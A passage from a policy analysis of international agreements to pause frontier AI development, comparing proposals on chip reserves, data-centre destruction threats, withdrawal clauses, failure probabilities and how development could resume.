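| Other countries | 45% | 12% |

While the deal lasted, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. If the deal failed and only the reserves survived, China would again have a tenth as much. The United States could therefore let China catch up during the deal without permanently giving up its advantage in chips.

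MIRI's draft tries to stop countries from going back to frontier development. Plan A accepts that they might, since its own forecasters think the deal could well fail, and tries to undo the progress made since the deal so that they would restart from where they were when it began. A barrier that only delays a restart would leave all the new chips in place for whoever eventually got past it. Destroying those chips would also restore most of the response window that a country loses in Gan's model as chips accumulate.

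However, the plan can't undo what people have learned. Developers would have to publish their training methods, so China would learn from American firms and keep that knowledge. Forethought also expects China to have caught up in chip technology. Researchers would know about methods the deal had prohibited and could start using them immediately. The countries would return to something like their old stock of chips, but with much better ideas about how to use them.

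### Hosts, attacks and false alarms

Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that a foreign power had promised to destroy in a crisis. Friedman objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations, although both have their own interests. The two powers could pay them or give them a say in the deal. But a host with a say could demand more money later or refuse to let anyone destroy the data centres, so the deal would depend on the goodwill of more governments.

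Friedman also argues that exposed data centres could invite an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on weapons that can survive a first strike, but these data centres would be valuable and easy to destroy. A government that feared losing them might try to use or seize them first, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction within hours. The plan reduces this danger by protecting the reserves and letting owners destroy their own equipment, so that nobody has to bomb it, but governments would still have a reason to act quickly in a crisis.

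The opposite worry is that no country would carry out its threat to destroy data centres. A nuclear standoff stays peaceful as long as both sides refrain from using their weapons, but Plan A requires a country to act on its threat after a breach, even though its rival will then destroy its data centres too. Forethought finds this the plan's most troubling weakness. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between losing most of its compute and joining the race with its data centres intact. The loss would be enormous, because the plan also exposes chip factories and robots to destruction, and by then they would make up much of the economy. If the reserves were no larger than the world's compute before the deal, they would amount to about one ten-thousandth of the total in 2040.

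Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would leave nobody to stop an attack based on a mistake.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can show that a country has launched missiles. A government might also use its power over a rival's data centres for other purposes. For example, China might decide that it would suffer less than the United States if both lost their chips. The plan has no settled procedure for resolving disputes before one side resorts to destruction. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought the plan would improve on having no agreement. That may be true, but a government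 would probably want to see the procedure before letting its main rival switch off its chips. MIRI's draft includes a procedure that gives an accused country five days to explain itself, after which the council can investigate.

Some of these problems would be smaller with fewer chips. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. But methods leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and some of the new methods may be harder to make safe. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the plan guesses that tight limits on the supply of compute alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The project's own team also takes a much stricter halt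 seriously.

### The price of joining

A stronger barrier requires larger sacrifices. Erasing a model deprives customers of a useful product and safety researchers of something to study, so shared custody is usually better unless the model is too dangerous to keep. MIRI's draft avoids most of this loss by letting people run existing models on monitored chips while limiting further training. MIRI acknowledges that its draft would still require the United States to give up its lead in AI. If the American government seized chips, the Constitution would also require it to compensate their owners.

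Friedman thinks the distribution of gains is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Plan A offers China access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections can't settle that disagreement, because they only show whether each side is keeping the terms.

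To make membership attractive, MIRI proposes banning AI chip sales to countries that don't join. Members could buy the chips and use them under supervision. This would be a strong incentive for a country that imports its chips, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry.

Countries could also accept the barriers in stages. MIRI outlines a path from joint declarations to confidential exchanges about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and only later to binding limits. Friedman also prefers to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back. The country that paused first could then keep the ability to restart within two weeks until its rival had joined, and both could give up their fast links or install permission-controlled chips at the same time. But chips would keep accumulating while the countries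 negotiated, and both would have to give up more at each later stage.

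## Agree how the pause ends and what happens if it fails

A government that gives up its fast links, or lets a rival help control its chips, will want to know when those concessions will end. It may refuse to join an agreement with no way out, especially since its view of the risks could change within a year or two. But if it can leave overnight, its membership won't reassure the other members. Finke notes that most work on limiting AI has focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end.

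Negotiators can't avoid the problem by leaving withdrawal out of the text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a state may be able to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example for AI would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Governments would then have to argue, in the middle of a crisis, about whether leaving was lawful.

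### How members have left other treaties

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements and found none with criteria that, once met, would void the whole agreement. Most of their exit terms deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a member leaves | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
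| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody has left |
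| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 | The United States has withdrawn twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

Several of the weapons treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice under this clause in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of that notice period remained. Its reactor was running again by the end of February, more than a month before a new notice period would have ended. Many governments have never recognised the withdrawal, but that did not prevent the restart.

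A withdrawal clause also can't help with a member that stays in and cheats. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

### When to relax the limits

Finke assumes that the agreement caps the compute in any one training run, and that members raise the cap in stages until it no longer restricts anyone. He proposes four tests for a condition that would trigger an increase. It should accurately track whether the danger has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to game it. Members should be able to verify that it has been met. It should preserve their sovereignty by leaving them a plausible way out if they change their minds. It also helps if similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

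| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries set up a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences are good enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

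These grades are Finke's judgements. The last condition is the only one he rates as highly accurate, but it is hard to define. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties to an agreement had accepted the first result, they would have relaxed its limits too early.

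Counting incidents is an easier way to decide when the pause should end, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. A few years without incidents from the permitted models would also be weak evidence that stronger models were safe.

Governments could instead ask a council of experts to compare the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement. Finke expects some governments to resist because they may weigh the risks differently. For example, a government more worried about unemployment than about rogue AI might not accept the council's answer.

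### Five years, then new conditions

Finke would postpone defining "safe enough" because nobody can do so yet. Members would accept the limits for five years and, at the start, set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a member could leave because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

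The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members first promised to research the problem, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts binding limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

Extending the limits beyond the fifth year requires agreement, so a country that wants to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for them to lapse. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to lift them, a country that wants to keep them could do so by refusing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is closer to the second approach, since its restrictions would last until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Finke also suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase, which would stop one country from blocking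 it but might drive that country out.

### Four months' notice

Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how fast an outsider could catch up. If a country that never joined acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared in 2010. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

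The calculation doesn't include the members' own restart time. If they aren't allowed to touch their equipment until the notice expires, the notice and the restart together must take no longer than the outsider's four months. A developer that can restart in two weeks would be two weeks late. One that needed 15 weeks to refit its fast links would be almost four months late, unless the agreement let it start refitting as soon as it gave notice. The members also need time to spot the construction, and the safe notice period would be shorter still if the outsider built faster.

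The members who stay worry instead about whether they can get ready before the departing country resumes. Four months is about 17 weeks.

| What the remaining members have given up | Time they need to restart | Ready in four months? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Fast links between chips | 15 weeks | Just |
| Chips and data centres, rebuilt at record speed | 18 weeks | Almost |
| Chips only | About half a year | No |

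A four-month notice period can still work when developers can restart in weeks. It is more valuable then, because without it the others might get only two weeks' warning. A developer that honoured the notice period and spent it preparing would need about 41 weeks to produce a new model from scratch, instead of 26.

But a country that can restart in two weeks can ignore the notice period, as North Korea did. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. The notice period is much more reliable if inspectors keep their access until its last day and the other members may restart at once if the departing country resumes early.

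Members could also set two notice periods. If inspectors confirmed that a non-member had a new data centre, a member might be allowed to leave in response after four months or less. A member that simply changed its mind would have to wait a year. Finke proposes a single period for both cases.

### How likely the agreement is to fail

The team behind Plan A thinks an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Friedman gives the figure as roughly 48 per cent. The plan needs the slowdown to last about ten years, since *AI 2040*, the scenario that describes the plan, delays superintelligence until 2040.

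The figure is one team member's judgement. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives some of the reasoning. It cites New START, which broke down over Ukraine, and the Iran deal, which the United States left within three years. Most of the older arms treaties in Finke's survey lasted well over a decade, which could support a more optimistic estimate, but few of them restrained a technology that was improving as fast as AI.

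If the risk were the same every year, a 50 per cent chance of failure over ten years would mean about 7 per cent a year. Finke's five-year agreement would then have a 29 per cent chance of failing before its deadline, and a 20-year agreement would have a 75 per cent chance. This is one reason the team wants to use the time to make progress on safety instead of waiting.

Another of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 20 per cent chance that, within the same ten years, a covert project overtakes the agreement or is on course to. This overall guess draws on several more detailed ones. The team expects inspectors to trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A well-run Chinese project might divert around 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, though it is possible that neither country will try. If breakdown and a covert project were independent risks, the agreement would have about a 40 per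 cent chance of avoiding both. The author thinks a successful covert project would be slightly worse than a breakdown, but considers breakdown the bigger danger because it is much more likely.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, even a covert project with all the untraced chips would take more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. One reader asked why it would need so long to do what an open race might do in a year. If a quarter of the compute means half the pace, as Gan assumes, a project with 0.5 per cent of the compute would take about 14 years to do a year's work. But the project should be compared with the firm that would have won the race, and no firm has all the world's compute. If that firm had a tenth of it, the project would need only four or five years. The 20 per cent estimate is therefore sensitive to the share of compute that firm is assumed to have.

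### The race to rebuild

If an agreement fails, both sides will want to restart first. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, warned that this urge could make a disarmed world more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. He argued that it is less useful to ask whether a country "has" the bomb than how many it could produce, and by when. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, but he thought India might need only a few weeks.

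Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans and trained staff ready to rebuild at short notice. Each would assume that its rivals had hidden some bomb material, since enough plutonium for a weapon would fit in a freezer. Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because all of these countries would start rebuilding if a war seemed likely. The first to finish could bomb the others' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless they let inspectors in to shut the work down.

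He saw some ways to reduce the danger. A country could make clear that it would promptly match any rearmament, which might deter others from starting. In a crisis, rivals might negotiate a "rearmament agreement", under which each would build a small arsenal while the disarmament inspectors watched. A paper from Brookings (2012), an American research institute, similarly argues that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers could rearm after a violation.

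Schelling was writing about bombs, so the comparison with paused AI developers is limited. Friedman's warning about exposed data centres is the closest argument about AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the further possibility that researchers could find a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. If both governments knew the method, each could use it in secret, and the agreement would survive only if both feared the result enough to refrain whatever the other did.

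The first country to rebuild a few weapons would gain immediate power over a disarmed rival. An AI developer that restarts a week early usually gains only a week's lead, so developers should feel less urge to go first, unless AI is already close to giving someone a decisive advantage.

### Three ways to resume

The members could lift every limit on the same day, raise the limits together in steps, or return to a lower level of compute and start from there. The table assumes a one-year pause during which the number of chips quadruples. It uses Gan's relationship between compute and research, with the pace just before the pause set to 1.

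| Way to resume | Pace on the first day | Pace six months later |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with every chip | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Matched steps, from the pre-pause level of compute | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| From half the pre-pause level | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In each case, the compute in use doubles every six months after the restart. Better research methods would raise all the figures.

Resuming all at once needs no further cooperation, so it happens by default if an agreement expires or collapses. It is also the riskiest of the three options, because both countries would be moving at twice their old pace, and each would have a reason to prepare in secret before the restart date.

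Matched steps are safer, and both Finke and Plan A rely on them. In Plan A, the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together and by the same amount, then stop again in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans. At each step, members can check how the stronger models behave before going further. But this works only while they trust the inspections and can agree on the next step, so it suits a successful pause better than a failed one.

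Restarting from a lower level is meant for the case where the pause fails, and Plan A keeps reserve stocks of chips for this purpose. But if neither country carried out its threat to destroy the chips outside those reserves, both would probably restart with every chip after a breakdown, whatever the agreement required.

Friedman wants any agreement to include withdrawal periods, outside arbitration of disputes, and national laws that can survive a change of leader. Arbitration would matter most after one side suspects a breach but before development fully restarts. Without it, a government that suspects cheating has to choose between waiting and racing, and with a two-week restart time, its rival may expect it to race.
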